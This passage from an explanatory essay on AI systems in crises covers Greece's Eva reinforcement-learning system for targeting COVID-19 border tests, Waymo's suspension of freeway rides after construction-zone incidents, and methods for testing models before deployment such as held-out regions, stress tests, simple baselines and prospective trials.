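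Constant supervision also has problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can tire drivers, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The study did not measure either effect. Doctors who review hundreds of predictions a day may face a similar problem.

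### Learning during the crisis: Eva

In summer 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only some of them for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. It worked as follows:

1. Travellers submitted a form with their origin, age and gender at least 24 hours before arrival.
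2. Eva sorted them into types and estimated the share infected in each type every day. It revised the types weekly, and in practice they depended only on country and region.
3. It gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated infection rates and some to types with little recent data.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

If Eva had tested only the types of traveller that looked most dangerous, it would have had no recent data on the others and could have missed an outbreak in a country that had looked safe. Setting aside some tests for types whose risk was uncertain reduced this danger, though officials needed an explanation of why Eva tested travellers who were probably healthy.

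Only about two in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so estimates for countries with few arrivals were noisy. To reduce this noise, Eva combined each traveller type's results with information from other types. For example, one positive among 50 travellers gives an estimated infection rate of 2%. If the information from other types is equivalent to two positives among 1,000 travellers, the combined estimate is 3 in 1,050, or 0.3%. Eva also discarded results more than 16 days old because infection rates changed quickly.

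Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October the ratio fell to 1.36, mainly because fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. They estimated both ratios by reweighting Eva's own test results, since Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva.

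Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections at the peak as policies based on each country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. Models that used those statistics to identify countries whose travellers were at high risk of infection did about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52. Because Eva used fresh samples from travellers, there was no need to assume that national figures applied to them.

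Officials kept control of larger decisions, such as whether to require travellers from a particular country to show a negative test before arrival. Eva suggested countries for this requirement, but policymakers also wanted to consider other factors. Eva's method suited border testing because it could choose which travellers to test and got results within two days.

### Restricting where a system operates: Waymo

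Another response is to keep using a system where it works and stop using it elsewhere. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, stopped offering freeway rides in all five areas where it had provided them in November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Days before the ban, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It continued to offer rides on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

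The company had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. California now requires evidence that the company's corrections work, which could take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a car makes such a mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 construction zones, a company would need about 3,000 typical encounters without a mistake.

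Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). An independent IIHS study of about 50 million earlier miles found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police.

The record and the pause are consistent because they concern different conditions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and excludes freeways from the human benchmark. A good average is weak evidence about rare situations, particularly ones outside the comparison.

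Restricting a system works best when its limits are easy to recognise. A car can be kept off freeways because its map shows where they are. Excluding only construction zones would not have solved the problem, since the cars had failed to respond to them properly. Health agencies face the same difficulty if they try to exclude patients with a new variant before a laboratory can identify it.

### Testing before deployment

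Official advice on human oversight is broad. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The Centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* describes a commentary in which two American physicians go further, calling for stronger governance and separate validation for different populations because many public health tools are in use without consistent standards.

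Failures in earlier crises suggest that developers should test models on entire hospitals or regions held out of training, and on later periods, at least one of which includes a disruption. When Lee repeated the supply-chain test using only pre-pandemic data, the loss of coverage was 6 to 143 times smaller, so a test on an ordinary later year would have made the models look much safer than they were.

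Stress tests change one condition at a time. For an X-ray model, developers could remove printed text or swap side markers. For a forecasting model, they could delay the data or simulate a variant that escapes immunity. Lee also suggests checking how much a model relies on its most important input. Across 16 tasks, models that relied more on one input tended to lose more coverage (rank correlation 0.85). Lee suggests a warning when that input accounts for more than 40% of total importance, but one model above this threshold lost almost no coverage, and the measure worked poorly for random forests and neural networks.

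Developers should also compare the model with simple alternatives on the same cases. An audio test for COVID-19 has to improve on a symptom questionnaire, and an epidemic forecast has to be more accurate than assuming next week's numbers will match this week's. Without such a comparison, a high score may only show that the task was easy.

The last step is a prospective trial, with the model and the measures of success fixed in advance. A hospital can first record the model's predictions without showing them to doctors, as American Express did in effect when it tested its fraud model before launch. This measures accuracy under current conditions but not whether the model improves decisions. To test that, the hospital could randomly choose which wards receive the predictions and compare their patients' outcomes with those in the other wards. In a fast-moving epidemic, conditions may change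 again before the trial ends, so monitoring has to continue afterward.
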